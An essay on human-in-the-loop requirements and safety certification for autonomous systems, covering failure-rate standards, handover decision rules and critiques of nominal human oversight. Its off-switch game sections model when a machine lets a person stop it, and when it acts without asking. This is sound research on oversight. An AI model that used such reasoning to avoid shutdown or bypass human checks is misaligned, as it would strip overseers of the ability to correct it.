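# Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for Certifiably Human-Safe Autonomous Systems under High Uncertainty

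## Human oversight, uncertainty and safety certification

Human oversight of an autonomous system means a person can make, approve or stop some decisions the system would otherwise carry out by itself. It matters most for systems that can injure people, such as delivery robots, driverless cars, drones and clinical machines. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without outside supervision and control. They add that the boundary between autonomous and non-autonomous systems is blurred, since a robot may plan its own path while someone elsewhere sets the destination.

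One long-standing proposal for autonomous systems is that a person should make the decision wherever uncertainty is high, and that an authorised body should certify that the system and the person together are safe for the people around them.

That sentence combines three claims. The first is that people should make the hard decisions. The second is that an authorised body can check whether a machine is "safe for humans" before it goes into use. The third is that the person will notice the problem, understand it and act in time, and that somebody can demonstrate this. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. A regulator might think certification feasible and still want no person in the decision, if machines alone had fewer accidents. Someone else might want a person to decide but doubt that anyone has shown how well a tired operator judges a street from a video feed.

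### One robot, three arrangements

A knee-high, wheeled robot delivering groceries along the pavement might come to a trench, some planks and a parked digger that aren't on its map, with no cones or signs around them.

With a human in the loop, the robot stops, sends its camera picture to an operator and waits until the operator picks a way round. With a human on the loop, it plans a detour through the road and sets off, while an operator watches and can halt it. With no human, its software alone determines whether it sets off or stays put. If the operator is away, the groceries arrive late in the first case, but in the second the robot drives into the road unsupervised.

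The handover is the moment when the robot passes the decision to the operator. If the operator then advises it to "go left of the digger" and the robot still controls its own wheels, the operator is giving remote assistance rather than driving remotely.

These terms apply to individual decisions more than to whole machines. The same robot could need approval to cross a road, run under supervision on the pavement and park itself in the depot unattended. The operator's duties between decisions also vary. Fisher and colleagues adapt a scale that the engineering body SAE International drew up for road vehicles. They distinguish systems whose operator must monitor constantly from those whose operator may look away but must respond to a request.

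### Chance, ignorance and the unlisted case

"High uncertainty" can mean two things. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation. A pedestrian walking towards a robot may step left or right, and filming ten thousand such encounters would show engineers how often each happens but not what the next pedestrian will do. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If the robot's vision software was trained on few pictures of trenches, it detects them poorly, and training it on more would improve it.

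Ontological uncertainty is a particularly awkward kind of epistemic uncertainty, in which a model is completely ignorant of something relevant and neither the system nor the engineers' safety work detects the gap. Burton and McDermid (2023) use the term in *Closing the gaps*, a study of safety assurance for automated driving. Suppose the robot's software sorts everything underfoot into pavement, road or grass, and a builder has laid a tarpaulin over the trench. The software may label the tarpaulin "pavement" with high confidence. Burton and McDermid conclude that resolving this kind of ignorance takes measures from outside the system. A person is an obvious candidate, but a robot that calls for one only when it registers doubt would not call here.

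Certifiers work largely from lists of hazards, operating conditions and required responses, so situations that nobody listed are hard to certify for. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the scene. It calls scenes that expose such weaknesses triggering conditions. Developers search for unknown triggering conditions, change the design or restrict where the vehicle may go, and then argue that few enough remain. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a number for "few enough", and they expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex system of this type.

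Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of robots in open work yards. If the engineers overlooked a type of moving object, a robot's evasive manoeuvre may be wrong for that object even though its software follows the specification exactly. The robot would pass a test against the specification because the error is in the specification itself, which the tester has to assume is correct.

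### What a certifier certifies

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system meets stated safety requirements. Fisher and colleagues describe it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, which relies on published standards for how to prove compliance. They observed in 2020 that most existing standards had little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty.

Manufacturers usually make an open world manageable by limiting a system to an operational design domain, the set of stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For the robot, these might be the pavements of one town, in daylight, at walking pace, away from roadworks. The manufacturer can then limit its claims to that domain. However, the robot has to be able to detect when it is leaving the domain, and an unmarked building site is outside the domain but has nothing to warn the robot. Troubitsyna, Alvarez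 and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report on a seminar of industrial and academic experts who saw the poor and inconsistent specification of these domains as a critical issue. The experts also wanted a common understanding of how much risk is acceptable when a vehicle leaves its domain.

A system that detects it is outside its domain should enter a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can reach by itself when it cannot continue. For the robot, this is probably a stop close to the wall. Some risk remains, since a stationary robot on a narrow pavement can force a wheelchair user into traffic, and an aircraft cannot pull over and stop.

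A safety function is a part of a system that is meant to prevent or limit harm and whose failure rate engineers assess, such as a bumper switch that cuts a robot's motor. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, gives the example of a railway level crossing. If engineers cannot be sure enough that the barriers will come down for every train, they can remove the hazard by building a bridge or reduce the risk by adding a function that intervenes. Ladkin also notes that airbags fit the official definition badly. That definition requires a safety function to achieve or maintain a "safe state" of the equipment, but a crashed car is not in a safe state even if its airbags worked perfectly. The definition above includes limiting harm so that it covers airbags.

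A safety case brings these elements together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Adler and Klaes, who use the broader term assurance case, divide it into top-level claims, evidence, and reasoning steps that connect the two under explicit assumptions. The assumptions often deserve the closest attention. In one of their examples, an infrared camera detects workers in a danger zone, which works only if their body heat shows through their clothing. Writing this assumption down lets the factory set rules about clothing.

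In the standards tradition, safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe system can still cause harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and what counts as acceptable depends on the current values of society. Ladkin objects that this definition makes every country's road network safe, because people accept the risk and keep driving. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads. This is a good objection, and it also applies to robots. A safety certificate means that the risk is below some limit, which people have to choose.

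### Safety as a number

Engineers state such limits as failure rates. For a function that rarely has to act, like an emergency stop, they count failures per demand, which is the fraction of times the stop fails when somebody needs it. For a function that acts all the time, like steering, they count dangerous failures per hour of operation.

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software, sorts these rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it.

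| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

As an example of how a level is set, suppose that each robot would hit someone about once a year without an emergency stop, and that the town will tolerate one such injury per 2,000 robot-years. The stop may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 0.0005, which falls in the SIL 3 band.

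The table ends at SIL 4 because IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the standard's first part, allows no target below one failure in 100,000 demands or one per billion hours for a single safety-related system. It treats those figures as the limit of what engineers can currently achieve in relatively complex systems.

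Aviation reaches a similar figure by a different method. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aircraft, grades failure conditions by their effects and sets a probability limit for each grade. A catastrophic condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so the aim is that no aircraft of the type ever suffers the event. The limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Hazardous conditions, one grade down, have a limit of about one in ten million per flight hour. The scale already accounts for the crew's capacity, because the hazardous grade includes failures that leave pilots too overloaded to be relied on to do their tasks accurately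 or completely.

As a rule, the FAA does not allow any single failure to lead to catastrophe, however improbable the calculation makes it. It uses the numbers to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. This caution is justified because failure rates make most sense for hardware that wears out at random. A software fault is systematic, so it is present in every copy and produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. In its draft, the IEC concedes that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, yet it permits a manufacturer to claim the target rate after meeting all of the standard's requirements. "SIL 3 software" therefore means software that engineers built with the methods prescribed for SIL 3, and no one has measured its failure rate. The IEC also notes that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but it gives even less guidance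 here and does not work out the requirements for that person in any detail.

### Why learned software fits badly

The prescribed methods assume that someone has written down what the software should do and that someone else can check the code against it. Machine learning doesn't fit this assumption, because a developer who trains a network to recognise pedestrians supplies examples rather than a definition of a pedestrian. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, describes such functions as driven less by specification and more by data. An assessor who reviews the code that runs the network learns almost nothing about which pedestrians it will miss.

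The AI entry in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers only error correction and is neutral at SIL 1, as *AI at work* (2021) points out. Commentators often write more broadly that the standard advises against AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability and Safety of Critical Infrastructures* (2022), for example, reads it as not recommending AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may compromise properties such as predictability, simplicity and a testable design. The 2010 edition predates most of today's machine learning, so it seems fairer to say that it does not address learned perception than that it advises against it.

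Adler and Klaes point out that a SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, whereas the image classifiers and similar models of 2022 typically got between one case in ten and one in a thousand wrong. Models have improved since, and the two rates are not fully comparable. A robot that takes ten pictures a second and misreads one in a thousand makes a mistake about every 100 seconds, but it does not crash that often because the next picture usually corrects the error. Participants in the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues describe made the general point that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of its learned component. However, taking more pictures helps only while the errors are independent, and a robot that mistakes a tarpaulin for pavement in one picture will make the same mistake in the next fifty.

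Standards bodies are trying to accommodate learned software. An international technical report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk enough for Class III. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, which is not yet in force, allows Class I, and allows Class II in combination with a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Voting on IEC's 2026 text of Part 3, which covers software, closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The companion specification is further behind. Its part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

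There are three competing positions on how to handle such machines. The first is to keep a person in charge wherever uncertainty is high, on the grounds that only a person can make sense of a situation the designers never imagined. The second is to certify the machine by itself within a stated domain, with a minimal risk condition to fall back on, so that its safety never depends on someone paying attention. The third is to treat the operator as a safety function, like a bumper switch, and to count the operator towards safety only as far as someone has tested how often the operator fails.

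## The case for keeping a person in charge where uncertainty is high

The argument for keeping a person in charge goes back to air traffic control. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951) listed eleven abilities in which either people or machines did better. Paul Fitts, a psychologist, and his nine co-authors wanted to help planners divide the work of a future control system between the two.

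| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
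| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Nobody would now list long-term information storage as a human advantage over machines, as Fitts's group did. The group expected such changes. De Winter and Dodou (2011) note in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the group compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that no one could foresee what later machines would do. The case for keeping a person in charge now rests mostly on improvisation, judgement and inductive reasoning (drawing general conclusions from particular cases), which a person needs when a situation matches no procedure.

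De Winter and Dodou also review sixty years of criticism of the list. Dekker and Woods objected that automation gives the person a different job with its own weaknesses, rather than simply removing a human weakness. An operator who now watches a delivery robot steer instead of steering it can no longer make steering errors, but may stop paying attention. Other critics pointed out that the list omits tasks that neither people nor machines do well. De Winter and Dodou still think it captures the main regularity of automation, that a job should go to the machine once the machine does it better. That seems right as a starting point, but tasks that both do badly are probably common where uncertainty is high.

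### From skills to expertise

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, added uncertainty as a factor in this division of labour. Her paper *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) builds on Jens Rasmussen's scheme, which sorts human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge.

Skill-based behaviour is physical control that has become automatic with practice. A pilot holding an altitude compares the actual height with the intended one and corrects the difference, and an autopilot does the same. Computers are usually better at this, because people struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes and take about half a second to react.

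Rule-based behaviour means following a procedure. When an engine light comes on, a pilot finds the right checklist and works through it. A computer will execute the steps more consistently than any pilot, but it depends on its sensors to select the right checklist. Cummings calls optimisation software at this level brittle because it can only consider variables its designers thought to include. A route planner may pick the fastest road without information about the accident that has just blocked it.

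People use knowledge-based behaviour when no procedure applies. They draw on a mental model of how things work to form a plan in a vague or ambiguous situation. Cummings added a fourth level, expertise, above this one. In her account, people become experts only by using their knowledge under very different conditions, so a pilot who has handled many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown for the same period without any.

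Cummings drew these levels as a diagram with uncertainty on the vertical axis, skills at the bottom and expertise at the top. The computer's relative strength declines toward the top. The uncertainty may come from outside the system, like birds near an airport, or from inside it, like a sensor that ices over or an operator whose performance varies. Uncertainty matters because the type of task alone doesn't determine whether a person or a computer should do it. Driving is largely a skill, but Cummings would automate a skill only where uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable.

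| Type of task | What Cummings would automate |
|---|---|
| Skill-based | Most of it, if sensors report the system's state and errors reliably |
| Rule-based | Possibly all of it, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge-based | The organising, filtering and combining of data |
| Expertise | Only support, since a person reasons better here |

Cummings's example of knowledge-based behaviour is the landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009. The aircraft had lost both engines, and the captain had to choose between a nearby airport and the water. He thought through the options using what he knew of the aircraft and the surroundings, and chose the river. Everyone on board survived. The flight computers also helped substantially. After a complete engine failure, this type of Airbus trims itself, calculates the ideal glide speed and adjusts its pitch for landing,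 which pilots find hard to maintain by hand. Cummings uses the case to argue for collaboration between people and computers as well as for human judgement.

One famous success is weak evidence about people in general, and the same article contains a counterexample. Also in 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed after ice caused false sensor readings. Cummings attributes the crash to pilot error and says the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. Her framework therefore supports keeping an expert in charge, which is a stricter requirement than keeping a person in charge. It also raises a problem for anyone hiring operators for delivery robots, because if the robots handle every routine case and most of the unusual ones, the operators get little of the varied experience that Cummings thinks makes an expert.

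At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings said that AI-based object recognition was still too "brittle" for "certifiably human-safe systems" and that people must be in the loop when uncertainty is likely. In one of her examples, a vision system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign after someone stuck a few pieces of tape on it. She was happy to fully automate tasks at the low end of her scale, perhaps in future phone factories, and call people in only when something broke. She also argued for certification in 2019.

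The workshop record also includes a limited experiment on people supervising an automated drone. Supervision through a computer helped under normal conditions, but this benefit disappeared in a simulated accident, when uncertainty was greater. Working through the computer then slowed things down, though the results were no worse than with manual control.

### Computer vision since 2014

Cummings based part of her 2014 advice on what computers could do at the time. She wrote that computer vision lagged far behind human vision, and that following a traffic officer's gestures would be extremely difficult for a driverless car. An image-recognition result with 15.8 percent accuracy was a recent "breakthrough". Surgeons still guided robotic instruments themselves because the sensors were not mature enough for the instruments to work without a surgeon's guidance. Knowledge-based reasoning was, "for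 now", beyond the ability of computers.

These statements are now out of date. Driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads, and AI models solve problems that people in 2014 would have called knowledge-based. But progress in perception was uneven. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Cummings described phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no apparent reason. By May 2022, the US road safety regulator had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. She also reported that self-driving cars had rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of cars with human drivers.

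More recent evidence suggests that people and models now fail at different tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared human raters with 18 AI models on short problems. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' least accurate tasks. Across 19 types of problem, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do better on the types people found harder. This looks like Fitts's two columns, with machines better at deduction and people better at perception. The problems were test questions rather than street scenes, so they are weak evidence of how well a robotaxi sees.

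The line between the computer's work and the person's has therefore moved a long way up Cummings's diagram. The method of comparing computer and person at a given level of uncertainty still applies, since it doesn't depend on any particular year's technology.

### When handing over pays

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern recognition system should refuse to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a refusal, the system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. With a refusal penalty of 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it should answer whenever that probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

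Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to refusing a case, regardless of who handles it afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) argued that a model working with a human decision-maker should also take account of that person's "expertise and weaknesses". *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of Chow's rule that does this. Under this version, the machine should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert.

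For a robot and its operator, let p be the probability that the machine decides wrongly, h the probability that the person does, L the harm from a wrong decision and c the cost of the handover. If the machine acts alone, the expected cost is pL. If it hands over, the expected cost is hL + c. Handing over is cheaper when

p > h + c/L

Suppose a delivery robot is planning a detour around a trench, and a bad detour would cause £10,000 of harm. The robot has a 4 percent chance of choosing badly, and the operator has a 1 percent chance. Asking the operator costs £50 in time and delay. The expected cost is £400 if the robot acts alone and £150 if it asks, which is £100 for the operator's possible mistakes plus the £50, so the robot should ask. It should ask whenever its own chance of error is above 1.5 percent, which is the operator's 1 percent plus the 0.5 percent from dividing £50 by £10,000.

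If the worst outcome were £500 of damaged groceries, the threshold would be 11 percent and the robot should carry on. The more severe the harm, the less the handover cost matters. For accidents that could kill someone, c/L is close to zero, so the rule is in effect to hand over if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

The argument for a human in the loop depends on h staying low as p rises. On a clear pavement the robot's error might be 0.002 and the operator's 0.001. The gap of 0.001 is below c/L, which is 0.005, so the robot should not ask. Now suppose thick fog adds 0.3 to both. The robot will choose badly about 30 percent of the time, but acting alone costs £3,020 and handing over costs £3,060. If h rises as fast as p, the gap never reaches the threshold, however uncertain the situation becomes. In that fog the robot should stop, which it can do without an operator.

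Whether h keeps up with p depends partly on the kind of uncertainty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't determine the right answer from the input, often because the same input can lead to different outcomes. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training data.

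The case for keeping a person in charge is much stronger when uncertainty is epistemic (due to missing knowledge) than when it is aleatory (due to chance). An operator who has seen many building sites can recognise a trench that the robot's training data left out, but has little advantage in predicting whether a pedestrian will step left or right. "Hand over when uncertainty is high" is therefore too broad a rule. Soen and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend deferring on cases that are "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert".

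There is some evidence that people and models find the same cases hard. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), five language models got between 4 and 10 percent of cases wrong when human annotators were confident, and between 24 and 48 percent wrong when the annotators were unsure. The comparison is rough because the annotators were unsure about only 21 cases. *Humanity's First Exam* found instead that people and models struggle with different types of problem. Both findings can be true, since a model may be bad at a type of problem that people find easy and still do worst on the individual cases that people find unclear. Neither finding gives the error rate of an operator who takes over a robot's hardest decisions, so that rate has to be measured for each job.

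When the expert is reliable, handing over a small share of cases can prevent many errors. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) used the length of a model's written reasoning to decide which queries to pass to a human expert, because longer reasoning tended to go with wrong answers. Passing on 7.5 percent of queries cut Qwen3 235B's error rate from 3 percent to 1 percent. This implies that the model would have got roughly a quarter of those queries wrong, compared with 3 percent of all queries. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94 to 97 percent when 20 percent of queries were passed on, with most of the gain coming from the first 7.5 percent.

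All of this assumes that p is known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow's derivation requires fully knowing the relevant probabilities, which engineers usually don't, and other researchers found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Cummings's *AI Deployment Lessons Learned* (2024) goes further, and includes the lesson that "probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty". If she is right, the rule describes well when a person is worth having, but a machine can't safely apply it by itself in the situations where it matters most.

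### The value of a veto

Chow's rule assumes that the machine will hand over when it should. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine that pursues a goal has any reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain how much the person would value a particular action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero.

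Suppose a robot can take an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the action when it would do good and blocks it when it would do harm, so the expected value is 7. The veto is worth 6, the expected harm it prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Waiting provides free information because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good before anything irreversible happens.

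People make mistakes, so suppose the person misjudges good and bad actions alike with probability q. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − q, contributing 7(1 − q), and the bad action goes ahead with probability q, contributing −6q, for a total of 7 − 13q. Asking the person beats acting alone only when q is below 6/13, or about 0.46. Even a person who was only slightly better than a coin toss would be worth asking, if asking carried no penalty.

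That tolerance depends heavily on how unsure the robot is. The next table keeps the payoffs fixed and varies the probability that the action is good.

| Chance the action is good | Best value without a person | Value with a perfect veto | Waiting pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 (switch off) | 5 | 33% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

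This is probably the best mathematical case for keeping people in charge under high uncertainty, but it also implies that as machines improve, overseers must be more accurate to be useful. When the robot is right 99 percent of the time, a person who is right 95 percent of the time makes things worse.

The single error rate q also combines two kinds of mistake, blocking a good action and approving a bad one. An operator with severe automation bias would approve everything. In the original example, the value would then be 1, the same as with no operator, minus the operator's cost. An operator who blocks everything reduces the value to zero.

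Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × v

Here, s measures how sharply the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and v is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive when the robot is more uncertain, or when the person's decisions track the action's value more closely. A robot that strongly expects the action to be good or bad loses more when the person overrules it by mistake. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

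In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Yet a robot with too little doubt would be difficult to correct. Two later papers support the need for some doubt. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot overseen by a fallible person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that the machine must also allow for people whose preferences are incomplete, meaning that they can't rank every pair of outcomes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to repeated choices between acting and asking. In this version, the machine learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high, so it needs no built-in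 doubt about what people want.

Applying this model to robots on pavements is a large step. In the original game, the person knows what they want and the robot is unsure. At the trench, the robot and the operator have the same goal, and the uncertainty is about whether the planks will hold. The operator may know less about that than the robot.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that deference can then fail even with a perfectly rational person. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The code suits either an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which system the computer has. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs from running the code:

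| | Old-system code | New-system code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by agreeing only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by asking only about new-system code and running old-system code without asking, since the worst outcome on the old system is a harmless failure. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

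Garber and colleagues prove that a machine should always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and never defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can reduce how often the machine should defer. For a remote operator who has one video feed from a robot with many sensors, the case for a veto depends on what the operator knows that the robot does not. The model also assumes that oversight places no burden on the person's attention, which is optimistic when an operator has other robots to look after.

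### Someone to answer for the decision

Some people would want a person in the loop even if the machine made fewer mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (Brown, 2026) presents guidance from Suzette Johnson, Robin Yeman and colleagues for managers of safety-critical systems. For high-risk tasks, they want the machine to be unable to operate without human input, so that a person is accountable for the final action. For lower-risk tasks, they accept a person on the loop. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to care about accountability. It argues that when machines replace human judgement, a software flaw becomes "a potential violation of law and morality" as well as a bug.

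Accountability can count as a benefit of handing over in Chow's rule. Suppose a town values having a person answer for each detour at £100. In the trench example, the net cost of a handover falls from £50 to −£50, and the threshold falls from 1.5 percent to 0.5 percent. The robot should then hand over some decisions that the operator, with a 1 percent error rate, is twice as likely to get wrong. This choice is coherent, but the town is accepting extra accidents in exchange for accountability and should say how many.

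A town could also get accountability without a person in the loop by making the manufacturer answer for the robot's decisions. Holding operators responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to decide well. Brown's own guidance likewise calls for checking whether overseers have the tools, access and authority they need.

Brown illustrates the point with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software detected the woman but kept reclassifying her, and it did not alert the safety driver, who was watching a video on a phone. Brown contrasts this with Waymo, whose cars can request remote assistance at a confusing construction zone and then follow the advice using their own perception. Brown attributes Waymo's better safety record to this design, but the companies also differed in their software and testing, so the comparison can't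 isolate the effect of the remote staff. The crash does show that putting a person in the driver's seat and making them responsible is not enough to keep them attentive.

### Situations nobody foresaw

The oldest part of the argument, and still the most persuasive, is that designers can't list everything that may happen, and people can sometimes cope with things nobody listed. Topcu and colleagues note that the surroundings of autonomous systems may change abruptly and unexpectedly, and may include adversaries. The GCSP policy brief *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) makes a current version of the case. It predicts that AI weapons will share the problems of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and latent failure modes, faults that stay hidden until particular conditions trigger them. It recommends strict governance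 and real-world testing rather than a ban.

Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, accepts that a robotaxi may be safer than a human driver on an average road under normal conditions, but worries about what it will do in chaotic ones. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues instead that autonomous vehicles could save tens of thousands of lives a year and that people's overconfidence in their own driving is delaying them. This is a good argument against requiring a human driver in every car, since ordinary journeys vastly outnumber unusual ones. It is a weaker argument against having someone available for the unusual journeys, because a car can drive itself the rest of the time and still request human help when needed.

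But asking for help works only if the machine detects that something is strange. When the robot mistakes a tarpaulin for pavement, p is high but its own estimate of p is low. A person who was watching the whole time might notice. The argument from unforeseen situations therefore leads towards constant supervision, which is subject to the limits on human attention that Cummings herself cites. Even an attentive supervisor can be confused about who is supposed to act. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), Cummings recalls military accidents that resulted from miscommunication between pilots and their aircraft, when a pilot could not tell whether the person or the computer was flying.

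## The case for certifying the machine without relying on a person

Cummings would keep people in charge where uncertainty is high, but she doubts that the person nominally in charge always has much control. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she responded to campaigners who wanted every offensive weapon to stay under "meaningful human control". That could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or watches it until impact and can abort. In both cases, she argued, the person often has a few seconds to take in too much information under severe stress, and is likely to make mistakes.

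Her alternative was "meaningful human certification". People would decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Manufacturers and the military would then have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies and engages those targets better than a person would in similar circumstances.

### Two military mistakes

Cummings illustrated the argument with two accidents. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. People were in the loop throughout, and the pilots themselves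 identified the targets and fired.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers missed the error.

Cummings treats the embassy strike as a case of low uncertainty because analysts could study the target, a building, for days. The pilot has little to contribute at the end of such a mission and is busy positioning the aircraft and watching for enemy missiles. A Tomahawk cruise missile, which compares the scene below with a stored digital map and uses no machine learning, hits fixed targets more accurately than a pilot does. She thinks the missile is already the more ethical choice for a legitimate target of this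 kind.

She reached the opposite conclusion about moving, unidentified targets like the helicopters. The image recognition of the time could fail on a school bus lying on its side, and battlefields are full of objects in odd positions. She therefore called human control of such engagements critical, even though people were "very much error prone" at them. In terms of the handover rule, the machine's error rate was still higher than the person's. She thought people would be obliged to use a machine if one ever proved better.

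The embassy strike is an awkward example for Cummings's proposal. A perfectly accurate missile would also have hit it, because people had approved the wrong coordinates beforehand, without the time pressure that might excuse a pilot. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but argues that it is at least clear who is accountable. Certification gives people more time to find an error and lets a second team repeat the check, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the error.

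She also admitted that nobody yet knew how to do the technical half of the job. Engineers could not predict when a vision system would misidentify something, so they could not say how a weapon that relied on one would behave in an unfamiliar scene. She wanted to end the American policy that protects manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, to give them a reason to find out.

### Oversight that mainly moves the blame

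Ben Green (2021) makes a related argument about civilian government. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect, partly because they tend to defer to the machine. Second, the policies still make flawed algorithms look safe to adopt and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

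Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Green does not argue for simply removing the overseer but, like Cummings, puts the most important human judgement before deployment, when people have time to make it.

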